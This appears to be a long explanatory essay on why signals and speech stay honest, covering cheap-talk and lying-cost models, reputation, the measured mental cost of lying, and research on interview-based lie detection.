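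With three messages, the client's average loss is 0.016, compared with 0.083 without advice. The adviser's average loss is always 0.0025 more than the client's, so both would gain if the client could trust the adviser to give the exact figure.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that messages divide the scale into ranges in this way under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the proof, but corrected them and confirmed the theorem. The children in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model who can say only "hungry" or "fine" are honest for a similar reason.

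Partly shared interests may explain why people trust vague advice from someone with a mild bias, but people also believe precise statements from speakers whose interests differ greatly from theirs. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that people in laboratory experiments also often communicate more than theory predicts. Something else must be keeping speakers from lying.

### Claims that listeners can check

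In their 2001 paper, Lachmann and colleagues suggested that listeners make lying costly. They started by asking why peacocks need costly signals if sparrows can manage with cheap ones. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality when she chooses him. She can judge it only later, from how well her offspring survive and reproduce, which also depends partly on chance, and by then she can't punish him for misleading her. The cost that deters low-quality males from growing a large train must therefore come from the train itself.

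A sparrow can test a rival's bib by moving closer or, at worst, starting a fight, so sparrows can expose and punish a bird whose bib is misleading. Later research has cast doubt on how much sparrows' bibs reveal, but the argument about checking doesn't depend on sparrows. Lachmann and colleagues predicted that animals and people will use cheap signals when their interests coincide or when receivers can check the claim, and costly signals otherwise.

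Much of what people say can be checked, often by someone who will meet the speaker again. Suppose a used-car dealer sells a car that gets 20 miles per gallon. If the dealer claims it gets 30, the buyer may later sue or warn other people. A claim of 10 would be just as false, but it is unlikely to anger the buyer. The dealer is therefore punished only for lies that help the sale, and the punishment grows with the exaggeration. This kind of penalty can keep signals honest without burdening honest speakers.

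The punishment has to be large if listeners rarely discover lies. If a lie gains the dealer $100 and one buyer in ten finds out, each discovered lie has to cost the dealer more than $1,000 to make lying unprofitable. One buyer may not be able to impose such a loss, but language lets buyers tell each other whom to avoid.

Punishment by listeners may also keep signals honest for longer than the cost of producing them does. Senders gain by finding easier ways to produce a signal, which can eventually make it worthless, as language models did to application letters. Liars can't reduce their own punishment in this way, and listeners have little reason to reduce it for them.

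### Why words can't have prices

Punishment by listeners also solves a problem created by combining words into sentences. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man who asks a relative for food using only six words: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". He can combine them into nine requests. If the effort of speaking had to keep him honest, it is unclear how much effort saying "two" should take, since he uses the same word to ask for two goats, two rabbits or two apples.

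Suppose a second goat is worth 20 to someone who needs it and 10 to someone who doesn't, while a second apple is worth 2 and 1. To keep requests for goats honest, saying "two" has to cost between 10 and 20, but then nobody would ask for two apples, even if they needed them. If saying "two" cost 1.5, requests for apples would be honest, but everyone who wanted a goat would ask for two, even if they needed only one.

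No single cost for saying "two" would keep speakers honest in every sentence, so the cost has to depend on the whole sentence. That is difficult to arrange if the cost comes from the effort of making sounds. But a relative who discovers that a man asked for two goats when he needed only one can respond to the whole request, and can be angrier about a goat than about an apple. Words can then take little effort to say, and any sound can stand for any meaning as long as listeners understand it.

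Lachmann and colleagues describe this account as a sketch, and they do not explain why listeners would bother to punish liars. Suing a dishonest dealer, for example, takes time and money, and much of the benefit goes to the dealer's future customers.

### Reputation without catching a lie

Rich and Zollman (2015), in *Honesty through repeated interactions*, showed that reputation can keep free signals honest even when the listener never finds out whether a particular statement was true. In their version of the Sir Philip Sidney game, the same child can beg from the same parent repeatedly. The parent never learns whether the child was needy when it begged, but knows how often the child begs and how often children are needy.

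Suppose a child is needy on 10 days in every 100. As in the earlier example, food is worth 0.8 to a needy child and 0.3 to a healthy one, and the child counts its parent's sacrifice as a loss of 0.1. Begging is free. If the parent always responded, the child would beg every day, since it would gain 0.2 even when healthy.

Now suppose that the parent feeds a child who begs on no more than 10 days in 100, but ignores one who begs more often. The child has 10 requests. Each brings a net gain of 0.7 on a needy day and 0.2 on a healthy day, so it does best to save them all for needy days. Lying would use up a request it will need later, and an eleventh request would lose it everything. In equilibrium the parent never has to carry out the threat, so an observer would see honest begging with no apparent cost.

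Reputation makes full honesty possible, but the parent and child could also settle into a much less honest arrangement. If the parent tolerates begging on 30 days in 100, the child will beg on all 10 needy days and on 20 healthy ones. With these payoffs, the parent would still rather respond to the begging than never give any food, and this holds for up to 40 false requests in 100 days.

The parent also has to recognise the child, deal with it often enough to learn its habits, and know how often a child is really in need. A listener who only counts requests may mistake someone who has had unusually bad luck for a liar.

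Rich and Zollman cite experiments in which some rodents and primates paid less attention to individuals whose alarm calls had been unreliable. Their model fits common cuckoos poorly, because cuckoo chicks call more often than reed warbler chicks and the reed warblers that raise them respond with more food. Most experiments have stayed within the normal range of begging, so they don't show whether parents would ignore a chick that begged far too often.

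### People who dislike lying

Speakers may also be reluctant to lie even when nobody can catch them. In a common experiment, participants roll a die in private and are paid more for reporting a higher number. The experimenters can't tell who lied, but they can see whether the group reported more high numbers than chance would produce. In 2019, Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond pooled data from many experiments on private reporting and found that people lie much less than they would if they cared only about money. They concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

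Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. The cost could come from a guilty conscience, the risk of an audit or the work of falsifying records. Even gullible listeners can create a similar cost, since an adviser who wants a client to invest 5 points too much would not want that client to invest everything.

Suppose the adviser now gives a figure and incurs a penalty for lying equal to *k* times the square of the difference between that figure and the truth. With *k* = 1, a lie of 5 points is as bad for the adviser as an investment that misses the adviser's preferred amount by 5 points.

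Almost every figure the adviser gives is still an exaggeration. Over most of the scale, the adviser adds 5 points to the right figure and the client subtracts them. If the right figure is 40%, the adviser says 45% and the client invests 40%. If the adviser told the truth, the client would still subtract 5 points and invest only 35%. The adviser doesn't exaggerate further because the cost of lying rises with the size of the lie. When the exaggeration is *x*, raising the claim slightly adds 2*kx* per unit to the cost of lying and brings a gain of 2*b* per unit. These are equal when *x* = *b*/*k*, which is 5 points here.

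The client can work out the exact right figure as long as the adviser can name a higher one. But nobody can invest more than 100%, so in this example the adviser says 100% whenever the right figure is above about 93%, and the client then invests about 97%. This is still a large improvement on advice limited to "a little", "some" and "a lot".

When lying costs less, the adviser exaggerates more and reaches the top of the scale sooner. If *k* is 0.1, the adviser starts saying 100% before the right figure reaches 57%. As *k* approaches zero, nearly every adviser says 100%, and the client can learn only from differences in how they phrase it. Those messages are as vague as cheap talk, so a very small lying cost achieves almost nothing when the scale has a maximum.

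By contrast, Kartik et al. (2007) proved that on a scale without a top, the listener can learn everything, however small the cost of lying, because the speaker can always exaggerate a little more.

### How a tiny lying cost can reveal everything

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model that separates the cost of lying from the cost of deceiving. A speaker lies by breaking the rules of the shared language, and deceives by leaving the listener with a false belief. Someone can do either without the other. If accounting rules value a building at the price a company paid decades ago, a manager who follows them exactly may still mislead investors. If every manager inflates the figures by 10% and investors know it, the false figures deceive nobody.

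In a simplified version of the model, a manager knows a company's true value, *s*. Accounting rules prescribe a report of *s* + *x*, where *x* is a distortion that the rules introduce. The manager knows *x* but investors don't. The manager sends a report, *r*, and investors form an estimate, *P*. The manager's payoff is

*P* − (*c*/2)(*r* − *s* − *x*)² − (*e*/2)(*P* − *s*)².

The manager gains from a higher estimate, but incurs a lying cost for departing from the rules and a deception cost if the estimate is wrong. The table shows what happens as the lying cost, *c*, falls while the deception cost, *e*, stays at 1. The variables *s* and *x* are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An uncertainty of 1 means investors have learned nothing.

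| Lying cost, *c* | Share of the distortion that reaches the report | Investors' remaining uncertainty | Average exaggeration | Manager's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 72% | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.01 | 9.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 | 99 | 49 |

Investors learn more as the lying cost falls. The manager incurs a lying cost for leaving out the distortion *x*, which the rules require, and a deception cost for including it, because it makes investors' estimates less accurate. When *c* is very small, the deception cost outweighs the lying cost, so the manager removes nearly all of the distortion.

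The manager also exaggerates to raise the estimate, and stops when the cost of exaggerating slightly more equals the gain. When *c* is small, the exaggeration is close to 1/*c*, which is very large. But on average it is the same whatever the company is worth, so investors can subtract it and recover the true value.

If *c* is exactly zero, the manager can add more without penalty however much investors subtract, so investors can no longer interpret the number. The manager wants their estimate to be 1/*e* above the truth, which is the same kind of bias as the adviser's, so only coarse messages can be informative, as in Sobel and Crawford's model. Even a tiny lying cost changes this because it determines how far the manager exaggerates, which investors need to know to interpret the report.

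The result depends on several assumptions. The manager must face a fixed, positive deception cost. Without one, the manager would pass on the whole distortion, and investors' uncertainty would stay at 0.5 in this example however small the lying cost was. Reports and company values must have no upper limit, or the manager would run out of larger claims to make, as the adviser does. Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider only linear equilibria, in which the report rises in a straight line with what the manager knows, and the estimate rises in a straight line with what investors know.

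Investors also have to know the costs very accurately. If *c* is 0.01 but they believe it is 0.011, they subtract about 90 instead of 99, and their estimate is too high by about nine standard deviations. In an extension of their model, Bertomeu and Cheynel report that higher lying costs can improve communication when investors instead don't know how much the manager gains from a high estimate.

The manager's losses also grow without limit as *c* approaches zero. Bertomeu and Cheynel expect that a manager would refuse to report if allowed to, and they warn against taking the limit literally. The result is therefore a poor explanation of why people trust ordinary speech, but it shows that a listener can learn a lot from a speaker who almost never tells the literal truth.

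They recommend that an authority that can set penalties punish deception heavily but tolerate some untruth. The authority can do even better by reserving the harshest penalties for statements that are both false and misleading. In their model, investors can then learn almost everything at almost no cost to the manager. Lachmann and colleagues' car buyer similarly punishes a dealer who overstates the car's mileage but not one who understates it.

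### When people still pay to be believed

Lachmann and colleagues expect people to use costly displays when listeners cannot keep speech honest: when people will meet only once, when nobody can check the quality being claimed, and when a lie would gain more than the liar can expect to lose through punishment.

Cronk (2005), in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, argues that costly signals need more than a conflict of interest between senders and receivers. The receiver must have reason to distrust senders in general, but this particular sender and receiver must both benefit if the truth is known. For example, an employer has reason to doubt what job applicants say, but the employer and an able applicant both benefit if the applicant's ability is known, so the applicant may point to an honours degree from an elite university.

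Cronk's other examples include political lobbying. Legislators have good reason to doubt a pressure group that says voters agree with it, so the group may get voters to send their own letters, which are expensive to fake. One member of the US Congress reversed his position on a health insurance law after receiving more than 5,000 letters for repealing it and eight for keeping it.

In the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches sometimes avoided killing each other without any formal agreement. German snipers would shoot at one spot on a cottage wall until they made a hole. The British could see from this that the snipers were holding back by choice and that they could retaliate if the truce broke down.

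A display can be informative even if it costs every sender the same because, as with begging, some senders have more to gain from being believed. Economists call this burning money, and Kartik, in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, contrasts it with signals like Spence's schooling, which cost some senders more than others. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that adding burned money to cheap talk can make full honesty possible if the speaker can burn enough.

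Researchers who study costly displays may exaggerate their importance. Cronk points out that researchers have often chosen a behaviour because it looked costly and then asked whether signalling theory explained it. He and his colleagues instead studied cosmetics, partly because they are so common. They found in preliminary work that most women neither try to deceive others with cosmetics nor succeed in doing so. Their hypothesis, not yet confirmed, was that most women use cosmetics to make their faces more noticeable and memorable.

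People also believe many cheap claims that they can't check, which is hard to reconcile with Lachmann and colleagues' prediction. Cronk's examples are warnings about punishment after death and a ruler's threats against rebels. The speaker may well benefit from obedience, and the listener may have no safe way to test the claim. Many people obey anyway because they would lose so much if they ignored the warning and it was true.

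## Does lying take more mental effort than telling the truth?

Someone who can't drive can say "I can drive" as quickly as someone who can, but may have to think harder to say it. Many psychologists believe that lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth, and they call this extra effort the cognitive cost of lying. If they are right, liars bear a cost that honest speakers don't, even when the words are easy to say. This cost is separate from people's moral reluctance to lie, because a liar with no conscience would still have to make the effort.

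Suppose a man called in sick on Friday and went to the beach, and on Monday his manager asks how he spent the day. If he had really been ill, he would only have to remember the day. Instead, the beach comes to mind first, and to hide it he has to make up a day in bed that fits whatever the manager already knows, including his sunburn. While he describes it, he has to avoid mentioning the beach and watch whether the manager believes him. He also has to remember the story in case it comes up again.

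*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) attributes the extra effort to three mental abilities. Working memory keeps the truth in mind while the liar forms the lie, inhibition holds back the true answer, and task switching lets the liar move between honest and false answers. Some evidence suggests that the truth comes to mind first. In one experiment, people answered by moving a Nintendo Wii remote towards one of two options. When they lied, their arms at first veered more towards the true answer.

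In 2014 Jeffrey Walczyk and colleagues proposed that lying takes more effort when the truth is firmly fixed in the liar's memory, and less when the liar has rehearsed the lie. They also thought that telling the truth could sometimes take more effort than lying.

### Timing a lie

If lying involves extra mental steps, it should take longer than telling the truth. Psychologists test this by subtracting the time a person takes to answer truthfully from the time the same person takes to lie. One common method is the Sheffield Lie Test, in which a computer shows questions such as "Did you buy a newspaper today?" and records how long each answer takes. The colour of each question indicates whether to lie. Someone who did buy a newspaper presses "yes" if the question is yellow and "no" if it is blue. Participants answer the same questions both truthfully and falsely, so a difference in time can't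 come from some questions being harder than others.

Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 studies that used this test or one of three others, with 3,307 participants in total. In the 90 studies for which they had the average times, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths.

| Test | How participants lie | Studies | Average extra time for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield Lie Test | They give false answers to questions they also answer truthfully | 47 | 180 ms |
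| Concealed Information Test | They deny recognising details they know, such as what they took in a staged theft | 32 | 49 ms |
| Differentiation of Deception | They lie about one set of items and tell the truth about another | 8 | 106 ms |
| Autobiographical Implicit Association Test | They use the same key for a true event and for false statements | 3 | 149 ms |

Across all 114 studies, the average effect was 1.26 standard deviations. Studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and small studies in this set showed suspiciously large effects. The researchers used a statistical correction that estimated that 23 studies were missing and filled in results for them, which reduced the average effect to 1.05.

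Psychologists call an effect of this size large, but it comes from comparing each person's lies with the same person's truths. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 1.05 means that about 85% of people are slower on average when they lie. People also differ greatly in how fast they answer in general, and those who are slow to tell the truth are usually slow to lie too, with a typical correlation of 0.88 between the two times. The average gap between lying and truthful answers is therefore only about half of the standard deviation between people. A slow answer is weak evidence that a stranger is lying unless one knows how fast that person tells the truth.

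None of the 114 studies found that truths took significantly longer than lies, but Suchotzki and colleagues had excluded one study with a very large effect in that direction. In that study only one answer in ten was "yes", and every "yes" was true, so truthful participants had to give an unusual answer. The exclusion was reasonable, but the study shows that a quirk of the task can outweigh the effect of lying.

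The gap also nearly vanished in 17 further studies in which researchers told participants how the test worked or how to beat it, for instance by answering more slowly when they told the truth. The average effect fell to 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. More than half of these studies used the autobiographical test, which makes it easier to slow down only the truths because it puts lies and truths in separate blocks. The other tests may be somewhat harder to beat.

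Two older reviews of interview studies found almost no difference in response time between lies and truthful answers, with effect sizes of 0.02 and 0.13. Suchotzki and colleagues blame poor measurement, since researchers often used stopwatches and timed only a few answers. They may be right, but this also means the computer results don't necessarily apply to conversation.

### What the extra time measures

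In the Sheffield Lie Test, participants lie by pressing the other button, whereas the man who went to the beach had to invent a day in bed. The test therefore measures the effort of holding back a true answer and switching to its opposite, but little of the effort of making up a story and keeping it consistent. An elaborate lie might take much more effort than 180 milliseconds suggests, but these studies can't show how much.

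Participants in instructed-lying tasks don't really deceive anyone, because the experimenter has told them when to lie. *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials during the preparation and execution of deceptive behaviour* (2024) defends such tasks on the grounds that they isolate the mental operations of lying by leaving out the motives and feelings of real lies. That is a good reason to use them to study inhibition, but a weaker reason to treat their results as a measure of the mental effort of lying in general.

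Researchers disagree about which mental operation makes lies slower than truths. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* describes a study by Evelyne Debey and colleagues in which people who were better at inhibiting responses showed a smaller gap between lies and truths. But Suchotzki and colleagues consider the evidence on inhibition inconclusive. They add that emotion may account for part of the delay, since lying may be more arousing than telling the truth even when the question is neutral.

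If lying takes more mental capacity than telling the truth, giving people a second task that uses up some of that capacity should slow their lies more than their truths. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018), a meta-analysis of experiments that tested this, found instead that the gap in response time between lies and truths shrank slightly, because the second task slowed truthful answers. People may normally answer truthfully so quickly only because they have capacity to spare, so the result doesn't show that lying is effortless.

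### Looking for effort in the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is more active. If lying takes extra control, regions that people use for other demanding tasks should be more active when they lie.

Christ, Van Essen and colleagues (2008) published the first meta-analysis to test this, *The Contributions of Prefrontal Cortex and Executive Control to Deception*. Of the 13 regions they found to be more active during lies, 10 were associated with working memory, inhibition or task switching. Later reviews found a similar pattern. *Can fMRI discriminate between deception and false memory?* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2019) combined 49 studies of 991 people and found ten clusters of activity, mainly in the frontal and parietal parts of the brain. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*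 (Meier, Ray and colleagues, 2021) found seven clusters in 45 studies. These reviews include many of the same experiments, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Farah (2014) and three co-authors also found considerable agreement among 23 studies about which brain regions were active, although no region was active in all or nearly all of them. They doubted that lying caused the activity. In many of these experiments, participants pick an item, such as a playing card, and later deny having it. When they see that card among others that have no significance for them, it may catch their attention whether or not they lie about it.

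Two experiments suggest that this is a serious problem. In one, three participants each chose a number and then watched a series of numbers in the scanner. All three showed more frontal and parietal activity when their own number appeared, even when they had nothing to deny. In the other, participants memorised a banknote and a playing card and later pressed a button each time an item appeared. The memorised items produced more activity in frontal areas previously linked to lying. The Concealed Information Test has the same weakness when researchers use it to measure response times, since its lies always concern familiar items. The Sheffield Lie Test avoids this by using the same questions for lies and truths, so its 180-millisecond difference is better evidence that lying itself takes effort.

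Most imaging studies also tell participants when to lie. *Spontaneous dishonesty does not specifically engage the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex* (Zhen and Yu, 2022) covers only experiments in which people could choose whether to lie. It corrects an earlier meta-analysis that reported consistent activity in a frontal region during freely chosen lies but included people whom the original studies had excluded. The corrected data, from 354 people, showed consistent activity only in the inferior parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, and not in the frontal regions that are most prominent in studies of instructed lies.

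This doesn't prove that freely chosen lies need no control. The analysis included only 19 comparisons, and some of the experiments asked people to fake a poor memory, which has little in common with a selfish lie. Zhen and Yu point out that someone who resists a temptation to lie may also be exerting control. If lying and resisting take equal effort, subtracting one from the other will show no difference.

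Lying may affect brain activity in ways unrelated to effort. *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain* describes an experiment in which lying and telling the truth were made equally difficult but could still be told apart from patterns of brain activity. If this result holds up, a brain scan might detect some lies that are no harder than the truth, but it would not measure the mental effort of lying.

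### Practice and preparation

People who lie often in an experiment seem to find lying easier. In *When deception becomes easy*, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues describe a version of the Sheffield Lie Test in which one group lied on 75% of the questions and another on 25%. In *Learning to Lie*, Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) varied the proportion of lies during a training phase with 42 participants. Suchotzki and colleagues conclude from these and similar experiments that the gap between lies and truths is larger when people mostly tell the truth.

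Lying may take longer than telling the truth partly because people forget that they were told to lie. Debey and colleagues found a larger gap when questions came slowly, and explained it partly by participants losing sight of the instruction. Frequent lying keeps the instruction fresh. But if most answers are lies, truthful answers become the exception and may slow down, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean that lying has become easier.

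Other experiments found no benefit from practice or preparation. *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity* (Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack, 2005) reported that lies took longer than truths by the same margin however prepared people were to deceive. In 2021, *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* still described a heated debate about the effect of practice.

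Spoken lies leave more room for preparation, because the speaker can work out a story in advance. A review by Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt, cited in *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech*, found that liars took longer to start speaking when they had little time to plan. Even a rehearsed lie may take some effort. In a 2003 imaging experiment that Meier and colleagues describe, both well-rehearsed and spontaneous lies produced more activity than truths in the front of the brain and in areas involved in memory.

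Some lies need little invention even without rehearsal. The man who went to the beach could simply say that he felt much better by Saturday and leave Friday out. Or he could describe a day he really did spend in bed the month before. Every detail would be true except the date, and he could recall them as easily as an honest person. On the cognitive account, such lies should take less effort, because the liar doesn't have to invent a story or check that it is consistent. Farah and her co-authors list omission among the kinds of deception that may involve different brain activity. But the four tests that Suchotzki and colleagues reviewed all require an active false response, so their average of 115 milliseconds can't be applied to omissions or borrowed memories.

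### Is honesty the first impulse?

If telling the truth is easier, people who have no time to think should lie less. Many experiments have tested this by giving people a chance to profit from a lie, for instance about a die roll that only they can see. Researchers rush some participants, tire them out or have them memorise a long number during the task to make them rely on intuition.

*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis et al., 2019) combined 73 of these experiments, with 12,711 participants. It separated lies that hurt another participant from lies that hurt only something abstract, such as the research budget. When the victim was abstract, relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by 46%. For example, if 40% of people would lie after careful thought, about 49% would lie on impulse. People who relied on intuition also told bigger lies. When the victim was another participant,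 intuition made no significant difference, perhaps because an impulse to be kind offset the impulse to cheat.

The contrast between the two kinds of victim is uncertain. Only 16 experiments had a concrete victim, and the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance. Results also varied widely between experiments with abstract victims. The estimated effect in a given experiment could range from cutting the odds of lying by more than half to multiplying them by five. On average, though, the evidence goes against the idea that people are honest by default when a lie would benefit them and no particular person would suffer.

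This finding is compatible with the response-time studies, because deciding to lie can be easy even if telling the lie is hard. In the Sheffield Lie Test, participants lie or tell the truth according to the colour of the question, and a computer times their answers. In the experiments that Köbis and his co-authors reviewed, participants decide for themselves whether to lie, and the result is how many of them do.

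For example, suppose someone rolls a two and would earn more by reporting a six. Talking himself out of cheating would take 400 milliseconds, while typing the false number takes 100 milliseconds longer than typing the true one. He would then lie 300 milliseconds faster than he would report honestly, although the lie itself is harder to produce. Response times for freely chosen lies therefore mix the effort of lying with the effort of deciding whether to lie, and can be longer or shorter than those for honest reports.

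Deciding whether to lie can affect how long a lie takes, as a card game in *People are less likely to selfishly deceive those who achieved status through virtue* (2025) shows. Participants, who were free to lie, took longer to lie than to tell the truth when the lie would benefit the other player at their own expense, but not when it would benefit themselves. The researchers did not set out to test this, so the result needs replication. But if every lie took the same extra effort, both kinds would have been slower than the truth unless something else made up for it.

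The effort may also depend on the person. In *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions* (2009), Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton scanned people who could earn money by lying about whether they had predicted a coin flip correctly. Honest people showed no extra activity in the brain's control regions when they passed up a chance to cheat, but dishonest people showed more both when they cheated and when they refrained. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, a commentary on a later experiment by Sebastian Speer and colleagues, reports that activity in one region involved in inhibition made frequent cheats less likely to cheat and generally honest people more likely to cheat. On this view, control helps people act against their habits, so honesty takes effort for a habitual cheat.

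Freely chosen lies may still require some effort that instructed lies don't. *Inhibition and cognitive workload during deception about planned behavior* (2026) describes experiments in which Ray Johnson and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp. A signal that the researchers link to keeping track of a long-term goal changed more when people chose when to lie than when they lied on instruction. But when choosing, they also had to lie about half the time, so they may just have been keeping count.

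### Too small to deter a liar

The best-established effect of lying is a short delay when an experimenter tells people to give a false yes-or-no answer as fast as they can. Most of them take longer than they do to tell the truth, by between a twentieth and a fifth of a second depending on the test. Nobody has established a comparable figure for prepared stories, omissions, or lies that people choose to tell for their own benefit.

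An extra fifth of a second of thought is too small a cost to keep speech honest in the way that costs do in signalling models, because nobody would give up a job or a sale to avoid it. At most, the extra effort could help a listener notice a lie and punish it. The listener would need to know how quickly the same speaker tells the truth, and a speaker who knew this could hide the delay by answering every question slowly.

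## Can an interviewer catch liars by making lying harder?

An interviewer might be able to magnify the small extra effort of lying by asking demanding questions, which could make a liar hesitate, contradict himself or run out of things to say. This exposes liars only if they show the effort and honest people answering the same questions don't.

Without help, people detect lies only slightly better than chance. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. Professionals whose work involves spotting lies do poorly too.

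Liars are hard to catch partly because lying leaves few traces. Many people think liars avoid eye contact and fidget. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, cite a review of 158 possible cues, nearly three-quarters of which were unrelated to lying. Another review, cited by Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, found a median difference between liars and honest people of a tenth of a standard deviation. Someone who judged by a cue of that strength would be right about 52% of the time.

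In 2019 the psychologist Timothy Luke ran simulations in which no cue to lying worked, but significant results were slightly more likely to be published. The simulated literature looked just like the real one. Many published cues could therefore be flukes, though this doesn't prove that every cue is worthless.

Combining cues can make flukes harder to spot. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues once found that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language together predicted with 90% accuracy whether people making emotional public appeals were truthful. UBC Magazine reports in *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* that earlier findings of this kind didn't hold up when she tested them on new cases.

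### Questions that are harder for liars

Aldert Vrij and his colleagues argue in *Outsmarting the Liars* that interviewers should stop waiting for faint cues and ask questions that strain liars more than honest people. One way is to add mental load, for instance by having people tell their story backwards or do a second task while they talk. The man who went to the beach on his sick day may have prepared a story about a day in bed, running from morning to night. That story is harder to keep consistent when he has to tell it in reverse. A man who really was ill would also find this harder, but he could fall back on his memory.

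Interviewers can also encourage people to say more, because an honest person usually has more to add, while a liar has to invent any extra detail. *The Segmented Interview* lists several ways to draw out detail, such as asking people to sketch the event or place it on a timeline.

Finally, interviewers can ask questions that a liar is unlikely to have prepared for. Two colleagues who falsely claim to have had lunch together may have agreed on what they ate, but not on which of them sat facing the door. This method relies more on gaps in their preparation than on the strain of lying.

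### Does extra load slow liars more?

Making lying harder doesn't seem to help catch liars in response-time experiments. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?*, a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 792 participants, found that extra load slightly narrowed the gap in response times between lies and truths. Participants answered questions on a computer, sometimes with an added burden such as remembering a string of letters, working in a foreign language or going without sleep.

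Without the burden, true answers took 1,019 milliseconds on average and lies took 1,205. With it, true answers took 1,054 and lies 1,201, so the gap shrank from 186 milliseconds to 147. The burden significantly widened the gap in only two of the studies and narrowed it in eight.

The researchers compare this to a traffic jam, in which a fast car loses its advantage over a slow one, but they admit that the explanation is speculative. It is also less certain that the gap narrowed than that it failed to widen. In the 12 studies that used a second task, the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. The narrowing came mostly from unpublished studies, which may mean that researchers or journals had held back results that contradicted the popular view.

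The participants gave quick answers by pressing buttons, so we can't conclude from the result whether telling a long story backwards exposes liars. But it undermines the assumption that honest people have enough spare capacity to cope with extra mental load.

### How much does the method improve accuracy?

The most favourable figures come from *A cognitive approach to lie detection* (Vrij, Fisher and Blank, 2017), a meta-analysis that included 14 direct comparisons of the new techniques with standard interviews. With the new techniques, accuracy was 67% for truths and 67% for lies, compared with 57% and 47% in standard interviews. Total accuracy was 71%, compared with 56%. Total accuracy can't normally be higher than accuracy for both truths and lies, so these figures probably come from partly different sets of studies.

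Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018), in *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach to lie detection*, objected that the analysis had mixed two kinds of accuracy. In some studies, people judged whether someone was lying, while in others a statistical procedure sorted the statements using features that researchers had measured. Such a procedure can find the best dividing line between lies and truths when the statements are already labelled as one or the other, but an interviewer doesn't have those labels.

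They also pointed out that accuracy in the control conditions was unusually low. Suppose people normally judge 54% of statements correctly, but a control group happens to judge only 46% correctly. A technique that has no effect, and leaves accuracy at 54%, will then seem to add 8 percentage points. The strongest support came from the least reliable data. When Levine and colleagues analysed human judgments and statistical classification separately, the advantage of the new techniques was much smaller.

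Vrij and his co-authors replied that the re-analysis supported their main results. It did leave the techniques with some advantage, but a small improvement on 54% is of little use to a police officer judging a single suspect.

Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, looked only at judgments by people. Average accuracy was 60%, but correcting for publication bias lowered it to 55% (plausible range 49% to 61%). Observers who knew what to look for were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

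*Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies* (Dando, Buchanan and Maras, 2026) shows that observers can miss a difference between liars and honest people even when an interviewer has brought it out. The interviewers used a questioning technique designed to do this. Two honest witnesses to a staged argument gave 24 and 27 pieces of information, while two liars gave 11 and 12 and spoke for about half as long. Even so, the 394 observers, who each watched one interview, were right only 52% of the time. Non-autistic observers caught 45% of the liars, and autistic observers caught 26%. With only four interviews, the exact figures may depend heavily on who was lying.

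The 76% for informed observers is more encouraging, but Mac Giolla and Luke warn that results varied widely, that publication bias may have inflated them, and that few researchers had tested what happens when liars try to beat the method. The figure also doesn't show whether observers need a special interview or just need to know what to listen for.

### One good cue

Verschuere and colleagues tested this by telling people to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was. In their early experiments, the statements were handwritten, so nobody was under pressure from an interviewer. Some writers had just staged the theft of an exam, and in their statements they pretended that they had been on campus as ordinary students. The others truthfully described what they had been doing.

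When judges could use any cue, their average ratings classified 50% to 52% of the statements correctly. Ratings of detail alone classified 65% to 67% correctly. These figures pool the ratings of many judges, so they may overstate what one person can do. In two later experiments that scored each judge separately, those who relied on detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time. Judges who also considered three other cues were right 54% and 59% of the time, probably because the extra cues distracted them from the best one.

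The researchers also tried the rule in live interviews with 23 honest people and 21 liars. Interviewers rated each account for detail from 0 to 10 and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They correctly classified 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars.

Most people wouldn't find this rule by themselves. When Bogaard and colleagues asked 246 people whether liars give more or less detail, 35% said less and 37% said more. People who knew more about which verbal cues work were no better at identifying lies.

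One weakness of the rule is that liars who know about it can add details. Verschuere and colleagues told their participants to lie, and they expect that people with more at stake would try harder to add detail. *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications* also points out that talkative people give more detail than quiet ones, whether or not they are lying.

In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, only 23% of observers who were advised to look for detail recognised a liar, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The advice made observers more inclined to believe the interviewee, perhaps because the liar's account seemed detailed enough.

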